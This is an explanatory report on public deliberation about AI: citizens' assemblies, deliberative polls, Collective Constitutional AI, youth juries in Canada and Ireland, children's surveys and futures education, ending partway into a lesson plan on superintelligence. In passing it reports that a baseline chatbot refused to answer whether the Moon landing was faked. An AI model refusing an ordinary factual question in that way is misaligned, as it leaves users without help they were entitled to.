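The best-known method is the citizens' assembly. Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide, according to Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. Most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The organisers invite a large number of randomly chosen people and draw the members by lot from those who accept. This is called sortition. They usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education.
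2. Members hear evidence from experts, officials or campaigners, and question them.
3. They discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator tries to make sure that everyone speaks and that nobody ignores opposing arguments.
4. The groups draft recommendations, which the whole assembly debates and amends.
5. Members vote on the final wording, and the organisers send the result to a government or whoever else they hope will act on it.

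The political scientist James Fishkin began developing another method, the deliberative poll, in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups, then answer the questionnaire again. They do not have to agree on anything. The poll measures how much their opinions change on questions that researchers wrote, whereas members of an assembly write recommendations in their own words.

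People's opinions sometimes change a lot during deliberation. In 2019, about 500 American voters took part in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the US fell from about 80% to 40%.

News can also change people's minds, so researchers often give both questionnaires to a control group that does not deliberate. If support for a law rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group, deliberation probably accounts for 11 of the 15 points.

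Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of this kind from October 2025. The poll covered a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about work, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If about half of each national group gives a particular answer afterwards, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273), or about nine percentage points. For Colorado it is about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after usually gives a smaller margin, because it removes initial differences between the groups.

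An online consultation is cheaper than either method, but it has no random sample and need not involve any discussion. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports on one held before France's AI summit in February 2025. Consultations like this are a good way to collect ideas but a poor way to measure support for them, because respondents are people who heard about the consultation and cared enough to take part.

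### The Swiss assembly on AI

In November 2025 a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it in full. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 and over. A survey about AI drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to give up four days. The 40 members were chosen by lottery from these 177, so about 97% of the people invited were not in the lottery.

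Volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to have a degree (49% versus 44%) and less likely to be on the political right (7% versus 11%). The organisers varied volunteers' chances of selection to correct for this. The final group had 15 graduates and 25 non-graduates, so a graduate who volunteered had about a 17% chance of a place and a non-graduate about 28%. As in polls, weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as an unusual interest in AI. Eight members were under 30, but none was under 18.

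On the first day, the members agreed rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts and began to identify issues, then held a preference vote that left eight groups of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day and wrote objectives for each. On the fourth day, they drafted proposals, debated them and voted on which to keep, while editors changed the wording on a large screen. The EPFL AI Center does not report vote counts, so it is unclear how much support each proposal had.

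The assembly produced 20 proposals. The table compares its conclusions with the survey, in which respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The organisers mostly reported the responses as shares of all choices, so figures marked with an asterisk are estimates of the share of respondents.

| Subject | Survey (734 residents) | Assembly (40 members) |
|---|---|---|
| State control | 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly | A federal AI office, new legislation and an independent audit body |
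| Telling humans from AI | 90% wanted AI systems to identify themselves | A label for work made by humans |
| Privacy | 68% made it a priority | Part of one of the five issues |
| Jobs | 17%* made preventing unemployment a priority | One of the five issues, with a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses |
| Access to AI | 10%* made it a priority | Part of one of the five issues |
| Uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40%* made preventing it a priority | No proposal aimed at it |

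The members and the survey respondents agreed that the state should do more. The members emphasized jobs more, perhaps because they could include five issues, while the respondents could choose only two priorities.

The last row is harder to explain. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. As in the polls about extinction, a list may have prompted people by naming this danger, whereas the assembly's members had to raise it themselves. The choice of speakers may also have mattered, since the first day's talks focused on how AI works, the resources it needs, and regulation and digital sovereignty.

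In the preamble to their proposals, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master", oppose it making decisions in people's place and ask for limits on what it may decide by itself. Their position is close to Ball's view and far from the one that Mills attributed to some Anthropic employees.

In a final questionnaire, 39 members reported, on average, a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view of AI. But in the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who knew more about AI were more opposed to building superhuman AI. The two results may not conflict, because a person can come to like medical AI and still oppose superintelligence.

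### The public's constitution for a chatbot

The Swiss proposals went to politicians and the public, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, used people's answers to train a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to prefer responses that fit it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe theirs was the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public.

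The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. On a website called Polis, participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they could add their own after voting on at least 30. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

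Software grouped participants with similar voting patterns into two groups, and the researchers selected statements by their support in both groups rather than their overall popularity. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, and the cut-off turned out to be 0.723. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement with 86% support in both groups passes with a score of 0.74, but one with 100% support in the first group and 70% in the second fails with a score of 0.70, even though its overall support is 90%.

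*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a group that votes differently from everyone else can block a statement, but it does not protect minorities that the software does not detect. For example, if disabled people are spread evenly across both groups, a principle that most of them reject can still pass.

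About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did about as well as the other on tests of knowledge (72.3% versus 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% versus 85.2%). When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

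The public's principles changed the model without making it less capable, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed those principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. Participants in the experiment also deliberated little, since they heard no witnesses and never spoke to one another.

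### Public input since 2023

The project has since moved to regular international surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, who answered through an AI-based interface that also prompted them for reasons. It found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though these people would not necessarily want a chatbot to govern them. It also found that 55% trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

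An eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The average of about 16 people per country is enough for a rough view of global opinion but too few to compare most countries.

AI companies have also taken part in deliberative polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on chatbots, held with Meta, that polled 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after deliberation. In November 2025 six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India.

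According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them for medical or financial ones. During deliberation, they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages from before and after deliberation or names a product that a company changed as a result.

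### Which decisions suit an assembly

None of these events was about superintelligence. The Americans discussed algorithms, chatbots and agents, and the Swiss chose jobs, education and copyright. The Belgian EU presidency's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* describes 60 randomly selected Belgians who discussed the future of AI in the EU, a subject broad enough to include superintelligence. Organisers may think superintelligence is too speculative or technical for the public.

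Whether AI is too technical for a citizens' assembly depends on the question. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at deciding what society values and how much risk to accept, and also well suited to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose technical failures, because that takes speed and expertise and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could decide in advance what they may do.

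This division is sensible, though risk and technical safety are hard to keep apart. Suppose an assembly decides that nobody may build a superintelligence unless the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If some experts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and others at 1 in 10, whoever chooses which experts to believe in effect decides whether it may be built. The assembly would also have to set a rule for when experts disagree, such as using the most pessimistic credible estimate. The assembly is entitled to set that rule because it is a judgement about how cautious to be.

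Ordinary survey answers are a poor basis for setting such a limit, because Coleman and colleagues roughly halved people's thresholds for acting on extinction risk by asking one question first. Assembly members would have time to notice such inconsistencies and decide which answer they stand by.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. They argue that AI companies and governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each would rather everyone slowed down than raced, but will race if it expects the others to.

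Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, which makes it the better choice only if *q* is above three-quarters. Outside evaluators could raise *q* by checking what each company is doing. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies would convince a rival government, and they want an assembly that is independent of both companies and governments.

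The result depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, the company does best by racing whatever its rival does, and reassurance will not help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A company that expected its lead to be safe and permanent would disagree. An assembly might still help by persuading voters to demand a slowdown, but it would then work through political pressure rather than reassurance.

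There are other ways to organise deliberation on a global scale. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2024, sets out five:

- citizens review AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly considers AI;
- organisers hold separate dialogues around the world;
- large numbers of people contribute through technology;
- existing deliberative bodies take up questions about AI.

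The first would fit Xiyue's task of reviewing institutions, and the second is closest to Landemore and Tang's proposal. Separate dialogues could include people who would never travel to a global assembly, but someone would then have to combine their conclusions, with all the difficulties Baum describes. In *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, Connected by Data was campaigning by 2026 for a mixture of community assemblies and global deliberation.

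### Who runs an assembly, and who listens to it

The organisers of an assembly choose the question and the speakers, so they can influence the result without saying anything false. In Switzerland, the main speaker worked for the organiser, and one proposal was long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members may well have reached that view on their own, since 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. The members also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But members can judge only what they hear, so they would not notice if an important argument was missing.

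Organisers can reduce the problem by having opposing sides approve the briefing material and by letting members call their own witnesses. For the forum on AI agents, academics and civil society groups checked the material for balance. For an assembly on superintelligence, both Altman and the people who want to ban his company's work would need to find the material fair, which might be hard to achieve.

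Another objection is that 40 people are too few. If half of a random sample of 40 favour something, the margin of error is about 15 points, so an assembly is a bad way to measure public opinion. Defenders can reply that it is meant to find out what people conclude after hearing the arguments. Organisers could put the same question to several assemblies to check that the conclusion doesn't depend on who took part.

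An assembly could come to accept superintelligence while most of the public, who haven't heard the arguments, still oppose it. The assembly's view probably deserves more weight as evidence of what is right, but 40 people cannot consent on behalf of millions who never chose them. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator could make mass deliberation more realistic.

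Governments can also ignore an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect. Its 99 citizens recommended legalisation in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. The referendum also answered the objection about consent, because it gave all voters a say.

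The Swiss proposals are officially only a "working basis" for discussion. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, business, universities and the public called for a permanent British assembly on AI. A permanent assembly could ask a government what happened to the assembly's earlier recommendations, but it would still need some power to make the government answer.

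### AI tools in deliberation

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and AI could make them cheaper by translating, transcribing and summarising discussions, or even moderating them. Chwalisz and colleagues worry that AI could also take over the work that makes deliberation worthwhile. They list seven skills that members exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (being open about feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

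They judge any tool by whether it strengthens a skill or replaces it, a distinction they take from the scientist David Krakauer. An abacus can train people to calculate in their heads, while a calculator makes it unnecessary to learn. AI helps members reason about the evidence when it turns a dense information pack into a podcast, and live translation lets them speak to people they could not otherwise understand. But AI replaces members' own reasoning when it weighs the competing arguments for them, and their own words when it drafts their contributions.

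Imagination matters most for posthuman futures, because nobody has experienced one. If members ask a chatbot what life with superintelligence would be like and then debate its answer, they may never consider a future the chatbot left out. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer tools that reply with questions, or that find earlier attempts to solve a similar problem. The chatbot's maker also has a conflict of interest if it is one of the companies whose plans the members are judging. The Swiss members avoided this by deliberating without AI.

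No one knows how much skill people lose by using these tools. Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that decisions are better when members exercise their skills, but leave measuring the effect of different designs to future research. Researchers could randomly assign some groups in an assembly to use AI summaries and others to write their own, then test how well each member can explain the strongest argument against their own view.

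The tools could be worth using even if they weaken learning. If they made assemblies ten times as common and each member learned half as much, people would learn five times as much in total. But a single assembly on whether to build superintelligence would not benefit from more assemblies on other subjects, so its organisers would have good reason to choose the slower methods. Public institutions may not be ready to make such choices. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

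## Youth assemblies, consultations and open-ended studies with children

The Swiss assembly on AI had no members under 18, and most polls leave children out too. But Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers everyone under 18, requires governments to let any child who can form a view express it freely "in all matters affecting the child". Governments must also give that view "due weight", depending on the child's age and maturity. Superintelligence would affect children at least as much as anyone else, so a government deciding whether to allow it would have to hear them.

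Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard but not to veto decisions, so a government could listen carefully, disagree and go ahead. The article does not bind companies, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never ratified the convention.

### Space, voice, audience and influence

People often shorten Article 12 to "pupil voice" or "the voice of the child". Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights in Belfast, argued in *'Voice' is not enough* (2007) that such phrases leave out much of what governments owe children. She proposed four conditions, which Lundy has since summarised in a set of slides:

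- **Space:** children have a safe and inclusive opportunity to form and express a view.
- **Voice:** adults help them to express it freely, in whatever medium they choose.
- **Audience:** someone listens. Child Friendly Governance's *Laura Lundy on child participation with a purpose* adds that it should be someone with a responsibility to listen.
- **Influence:** adults act on the view "as appropriate".

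Ireland's government endorsed the Lundy model in its 2015–2020 strategy on young people's participation, according to the EU Children's Participation Platform's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2024).

The last condition is the hardest to check. Counting the recommendations that a government adopts is a poor measure of influence unless we know what the government would have done without them. A minister may give a 12-year-old's proposal due weight and still reject it for good reasons, or adopt a proposal that didn't influence her because she had already decided on it.

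### Canada's Gen(Z)AI assembly

In the largest youth assembly on AI so far, Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues (2026, *Gen(Z)AI*) brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23 in Canada over seven months. The organisers recruited volunteers across the country and chose members by lottery, balancing gender, sexual orientation, ethnic identity and Indigeneity. Most members were too old for Article 12 to apply, but Lundy's conditions are a reasonable test for any group that politicians tend to overlook.

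The organisers held four forums of about 25 people, each on a topic they had chosen: chatbots in Toronto, the reliability of information in Montreal, data privacy in Vancouver and age checks in Halifax. Each forum began with a day of online talks and questions, followed by two days in person. Groups of five to seven discussed their values, identified problems and drafted solutions. Members then walked around the room to read and vote on one another's drafts, and revised them together.

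The members made 17 recommendations. They wanted less addictive chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, privacy by default and legal rights over one's own likeness. They also wanted an independent public body to enforce AI safety standards, and an age-verification system that uses anonymous digital tokens to restrict access to generative AI.

Every recommendation needed at least 90% support, or 23 votes in a forum of 25, so any three members could block a proposal. This protects minorities, but it also excludes divisive proposals. If 80% of young Canadians supported a proposal and 25 young Canadians chosen at random voted without changing their minds, the chance of 23 or more votes in favour would be about 10%. American adults are more divided over superintelligence than that 80–20 split. Unless discussion brought people much closer together, an assembly with a 90% rule could debate superintelligence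 at length without agreeing on any recommendations.

After each forum, young people and AI experts elsewhere in Canada could vote and comment on its proposals, according to the *Gen(Z)AI online participation report*. Simon Fraser University's *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety* (2026) reports that representatives then took the recommendations to the ministers for AI and culture and to members of both houses of parliament. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the ideas about chatbots "really important", according to Narcity's *Report calls for curbs on addictive AI chatbots*.

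Less than two months later, the government introduced a bill to ban under-16s from having social media accounts and to make chatbot services limit harmful content (AFP, *Canada moves to ban under-16s from social media, regulate AI*, 2026). Chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly" and would need procedures for users at risk of suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A national AI strategy and a privacy bill came out in the same fortnight (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026).

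The government included chatbots in its law on online harms, as Hayes and colleagues had urged. But it was already working on the legislation when they reported, and an earlier bill in 2024 had given social media companies a similar duty. The assembly may have strengthened the case for covering chatbots, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the bill. Members of the Halifax forum warned that restrictions like the ban on social media accounts could push young people onto unmoderated and dangerous platforms.

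### Ireland's youth juries

The National Youth Council of Ireland organised six smaller juries with help from the country's Ombudsman for Children. Murray (2026) reports in *Irish Young People Decode AI* that each had eight members and that the 48 jurors were aged 12 to 22. The council advertised on social media and emailed more than 400 schools in disadvantaged areas, youth services and local youth councils. It asked applicants for contact and demographic details but not whether they were interested in AI, then used software to pick jurors at random within quotas.

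Unlike the Canadians, the Irish applicants had some control over the agenda. The organisers listed 11 topics, and applicants voted for the four they thought most important. The juries covered the six most popular topics: jobs, education, misinformation, the environment, laws, and chatbots.

Each jury met once online and then for a day in Dublin, where most juries heard from an outside expert. Together they made 61 recommendations. The education jury wanted a free, publicly owned chatbot that would help students learn without writing their essays for them. The jobs jury wanted employers to test AI against human work before making anyone redundant, and the chatbot jury wanted a permanent on-screen warning, "This is not a real person." Two juries opposed banning under-16s from AI or social media and preferred stricter regulation.

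In May 2026 six jurors presented the findings to members of the Irish parliament. The council planned a publicity campaign for later in the year, but Murray mentions no commitment from the government. The jury on laws recommended that the European Union adopt a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but the EU had withdrawn the proposal in October 2025.

### A survey of children in 49 countries

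In July 2026 a coalition including the UN human rights office published the 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, a consultation intended for UN talks on governing AI. It surveyed 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 through an open invitation, not a random sample, so its percentages describe only the children who answered.

Thirteen young people from the organisers' advisory boards helped to shape the questionnaire, interpreted the results in two discussions and worked on the recommendations. The other children could only answer multiple-choice questions. The organisers chose this format to protect children's privacy and wellbeing, but it left respondents little "voice" in Lundy's sense.

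When asked what worried them most, 68% of the children chose fake information, 42% chose losing the ability to think critically, and 35% chose AI replacing jobs. Half said AI companies should be responsible for making AI safe and good for children, while 37% said governments should be. The eight recommendations include stronger laws, safer design, less addictive products, and lessons on how AI works.

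The coalition promised to present the findings at policy events and to post updates for the children who took part, but the published findings included no commitment from any government or company to respond.

### Essays and collages about the future

Open-ended writing tasks can show how young people picture the future. *Young people's technological images of the future* (Rasa and Laherto, 2022) analysed 58 essays by 57 Finnish secondary school students, written in 2018 and 2019. The students described a typical summer day in 2035 or 2040, in a world they would like to live in. They also completed sentences such as "my biggest fears and concerns are".

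To compare such different essays, the researchers coded every passage about technology, 385 in all, most of them one to five sentences long. They labelled each passage with the technology and its effect, so a remark about greener air travel became "transport" and "environment". They developed the list of labels as they read, merging those that rarely occurred. Finally, they marked each passage as positive (244), neutral (86) or negative (55).

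Coding involves judgement, so researchers often have two people code the same passages and measure how far they agree beyond chance. If two coders assigned the three ratings at random in the proportions above, they would agree on about 47% of passages. If they agreed on 80%, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa would be (0.80 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rasa and Laherto instead discussed unclear passages until they agreed. This can produce more thoughtful labels, but it gives outsiders no measure of how differently another team might have coded the essays.

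In their essays, students could express mixed views that a questionnaire asking only whether technology makes life better would miss. They tended to like individual inventions but worried more about the overall direction of technology, and one feared that "we might lose our humanity". One student imagined people controlling computers by thought, and a society split between those who saw no danger in this and those who opposed it completely. Others described similar technology simply as a convenient way to use their devices.

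The numbers are less useful because they count passages, so one student who wrote a lot about robots could be counted several times. The students had also volunteered for an extra science course about the future, and were asked to describe a future they would like. The essays also do not represent a single outlook shared by a generation. Nikula, Järvinen and Laiho (2020), in *The Contradictory Role of Technology in Finnish Young People's Images*, found four distinct visions of technology in schools among essays by 89 Finns aged 15 to 18.

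Writing suits some people better than others. In 2024, for *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*, Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues worked with 22 people aged 13 to 18 at two British secondary schools and a school for pupils with additional needs. Over 16 workshops, they made maps, collages and a small magazine, and experimented with AI tools. The participants also made protest placards as if they were students in 2074.

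Some participants drew AI as a beautiful sphere with something ominous underneath. Many thought the real threat was the people who design or misuse AI, which was also the more common answer among American adults in the Quinnipiac poll. They trusted schools to keep them safe and hardly criticised the use of AI there. Even the schools they imagined for the distant future were much like today's. The AI image tools may have contributed to this, because prompts for future schools produced rows of desks and blackboards. Chwalisz and colleagues feared this danger to imagination in citizens' assemblies.

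Ross and colleagues concentrated on what they call "glows", moments or objects that struck them as intriguing or emotionally intense, rather than coding everything. This method can pick up a joke or a flash of anger that a coding scheme would miss. But it depends heavily on what interests the researchers, so it is better for finding ideas to investigate than for showing that young people in general hold them.

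### Why superintelligence is mostly missing

None of the recommendations from Canada, Ireland or the global survey mentions superintelligence, human extinction or posthuman futures. Related ideas did come up, mostly in the more open-ended studies.

| Study | What adults asked about | What young people said about more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Four topics, all about existing technology | One member called progress towards machines that simulate consciousness "both fascinating and terrifying" |
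| Murray | 11 topics, the closest being "Experimental AIs & Testing" | 25 applicants voted for that topic |
| 5Rights Foundation | Ten listed worries, none about losing control of AI | 59% said AI should never replace "decisions made by humans" |
| Ross and colleagues | Generative AI, especially in education | Participants listed AI taking over the world among ideas they had heard |
| Rasa and Laherto | Life in a desirable 2035 or 2040 | Essays mentioned superhuman AI, an AI catastrophe and a Mars colony ruled by AI |

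Young people may have said little about superintelligence because adults didn't ask about it. In Canada the omission was deliberate. Hayes and colleagues accept that catastrophic risk is a serious concern, but complain that it has drawn policymakers towards "speculative futures" and away from systems already in use. They designed the assembly to correct that, so the lack of any recommendation on superintelligence is no evidence that members thought it unimportant. In the British workshops, participants raised the idea of an AI takeover themselves, but they did so during an exercise on myths and misunderstandings about AI, which may have discouraged them from taking it seriously.

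The other explanation is that young people care more about harms they can already see. The Irish vote is the best evidence for this. Applicants could cast four votes each and cast 652 in total, so there were 163 applicants if everyone used all four. On that assumption, about 66% chose jobs and 15% chose experimental AI, while only four people chose "Other". However, "Experimental AIs & Testing" is vague, and someone afraid of superintelligence could sensibly have voted for "AI Laws & Regulations" instead. The organisers also took some topics from the government's AI strategy and its advisers, so the list reflected official priorities.

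The Finnish students could write about anything, and only 14 of their 385 passages were about catastrophes or other major risks, including nuclear war. The setting may partly explain this, since they were describing a pleasant summer day, and they were also writing years before ChatGPT. Rasa and Laherto suspected that the student who wrote about living on Mars under an AI was not being serious. They may be right, and the written passage at least let them notice a possible joke, whereas a joke answer on a questionnaire looks like any other.

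Both explanations are probably partly true. The adults' choice of topics largely explains why superintelligence is missing from the recommendations. If they had offered it, it would probably still have ranked well below jobs and education, as AI in general ranks below other issues among American voters. But a low ranking would not mean that young people were indifferent, since nearly half of the American teenagers polled in 2024 worried about AI escaping human control. The Irish organisers could have tested this easily by adding "AI much more capable than humans" to their list.

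### Tokenism, selection and editing

Young people often complain of tokenism. Members of Gen(Z)AI said that adults usually consult them only after making the main decisions. Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that young advocates said much the same at a British policy meeting in April 2026. The advocates added that organisers keep inviting the same individuals, and asked for proper briefings beforehand and follow-up meetings. The Canadian and Irish organisers did better by choosing members by lottery and taking them to meet politicians. But no politician had promised to answer each recommendation with reasons, which would have made it much easier to tell whether anyone gave the recommendations due weight.

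The Irish juries were chosen by lottery from volunteers, which still favours the kinds of people who volunteer. They had a minimum of four LGBT members and ended up with 20 out of 48. Half the jurors were aged 15 to 17, twice the target, and none was a Traveller or Roma. The juries met their targets for disabled people and early school leavers, and the form did not ask about AI, which probably helped to attract people with no special interest in it. Even so, the mix of jurors may have affected the results. Teenagers close to 16 have an obvious reason to oppose a ban on under-16s, and LGBT teenagers may depend more than most on friends they have met online.

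Adults also choose what participants hear. None of the speakers at the Toronto forum on chatbots worked for a company that makes them. One of the forum's funders, the Waltons Trust, runs a grant programme to reduce children's screen time, and the head of that programme sat on the advisory board. The forum's first recommendation was to tackle addictive design. Members may well have reached it on their own, since several said they found it hard to stop relying on chatbots.

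In Ireland, Microsoft's national technology officer wrote the briefing papers. Murray names no outside speaker for the environment jury, so its main source on data centres was Microsoft, which runs them. The jurors accepted that data centres mattered to the economy, but wanted to halt new ones until the government had environmental safeguards in place. The jury on laws, also briefed by Microsoft, concluded that technology companies should not lead the debate on regulation. At least on these points, the jurors did not simply repeat what the industry might have wanted.

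Editing is another risk, because adults usually write the final report. Hayes and colleagues printed the Canadian recommendations exactly as members wrote them and kept their own analysis separate. In Ireland, two randomly chosen members of each jury checked the draft against the original notes. For the global survey, the 13 young advisers reviewed a text that adults had helped to draft and edit, but it still overstated some results. One recommendation presents children as clear that AI should never replace doctors or therapists, but only 41% of those surveyed chose that option.

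Ross and colleagues question whether adults should be asking young people at all. Students who learn to criticise the AI in their schools but cannot change it may only become cynical about one of the few institutions they trust. They may also feel responsible for problems that adults created. The worry is even stronger for superintelligence, because a 14-year-old can complain to a teacher about a bad homework app but has no similar way to object to superintelligence. Keeping children out of the discussion would spare them some anxiety but leave the decision entirely to others. If adults do ask, they should say beforehand who will read the answers and what those people can change.

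## Teaching about long-term technological risk

Young people may need to be taught about superintelligence before they can give considered views on it. Schools are the obvious place to do this, but their AI lessons mostly cover how to use today's systems sensibly. A teacher who goes further has to decide how frightening to make the lessons and whether to tell students what to think.

### What schools teach about AI

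Two international frameworks describe what students should learn about AI. UNESCO published one in 2024, with 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and system design. The European Commission and the OECD presented the other in June 2026 (OECD / European Union, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). It has 19 competences, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*).

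UNESCO treats ethics as a separate area, in which students progress from "embodied ethics" through "safe and responsible use" to "ethics by design". The Commission and the OECD spread ethics across all the competences. In the competence that covers it most explicitly, students judge whether a particular use of AI fits "ethical principles and human values". Advanced students apply several principles at once and consider who might benefit and who might be harmed.

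Neither framework has a competence on superintelligence, human extinction or posthuman futures. UNESCO comes closest with "citizenship in the era of AI". One suggested activity in the European framework has students discuss the long-term pros and cons of an AI tool, but the tool uses people's browsing history to advertise discounts. A teacher could discuss superintelligence under the competence on ethical principles, but would have to write the lesson and defend it to parents without official guidance.

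The European framework may still influence what students think about superintelligence. At the basic level, they learn that AI is a non-human tool that "lacks authentic context or understanding". Advanced students practise explaining AI systems without attributing human traits to them. This is useful for a teenager who believes that a chatbot loves her. But philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether AI systems understand anything. Students could also wrongly conclude that a tool can't escape human control, even though a chess program can beat people without any desire to win.

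Other parts of the framework encourage students to think that people have a choice. Students should see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable", and Rowe says they should learn that refusing to use AI can be a responsible decision. Both ideas conflict with the "silent consensus" that Ball criticised, in which a handover to AI is bound to happen.

### Futures education

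Futures education pays more attention to the distant future. American schools began offering futures courses in the mid-1960s. Students compare possible, probable and preferable futures instead of trying to predict what will happen. They often draw these futures as a "futures cone", which widens with time because more becomes possible.

A related aim is futures literacy. In *Transforming the Future*, Miller defines it as a capability that lets people decide, among other things, "why and how to use their imagination" to bring a future that does not exist into the present. UNESCO teaches it in workshops called Futures Literacy Laboratories. Participants typically describe the future they expect and the one they hope for, then explore a deliberately unfamiliar future to expose assumptions they had not noticed. A participant might realise, for example, that every future she had imagined included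 schools and paid jobs. GESDA's *Futures Literacy* acknowledges that relatively little scientific research has directly studied how people anticipate the future.

For *You can't really learn the future*, Selwyn, Kaviani and colleagues (2024) helped design a three-day course on AI, climate and energy for 12- to 14-year-olds at two government schools in Melbourne. Students investigated their school's energy use, invented utopian and dystopian schools of 2050, and then presented a day in the life of a future student. Afterwards the researchers interviewed all 61 participants in groups about what they thought of such lessons.

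The students rated the course highly, but most did not want futures education as a regular subject. They thought schools should teach solid facts, and many compared the course unfavourably with history, which covers events that have already happened. "You can't really learn the future", one girl said. The teacher reported that students suspected her of withholding the right answer. Others complained about talking instead of acting. One girl pointed out that they could have picked up hundreds of kilograms of litter in the four hours they spent discussing it.

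A minority liked the lack of right answers, and one boy said the course had helped him see the future more positively than YouTube did. Only 14 of the 61 participants were boys. Students may also have been polite to researchers who had helped to design the course. Their doubts about making it a regular subject are more convincing as a result, because a polite student would have tended to hide them. Selwyn and colleagues suggest that libraries and youth clubs might suit futures education better than schools.

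### A lesson sequence on superintelligence

A teacher could turn these ideas into four 50-minute lessons for students aged 15 and over. The teacher should explain at the start that marks will depend on the quality of students' reasons, not their conclusions.

In the first lesson, before any teaching, students privately rank five outcomes from best to worst. They write one reason, say how sure they are, and sign with a code instead of a name.

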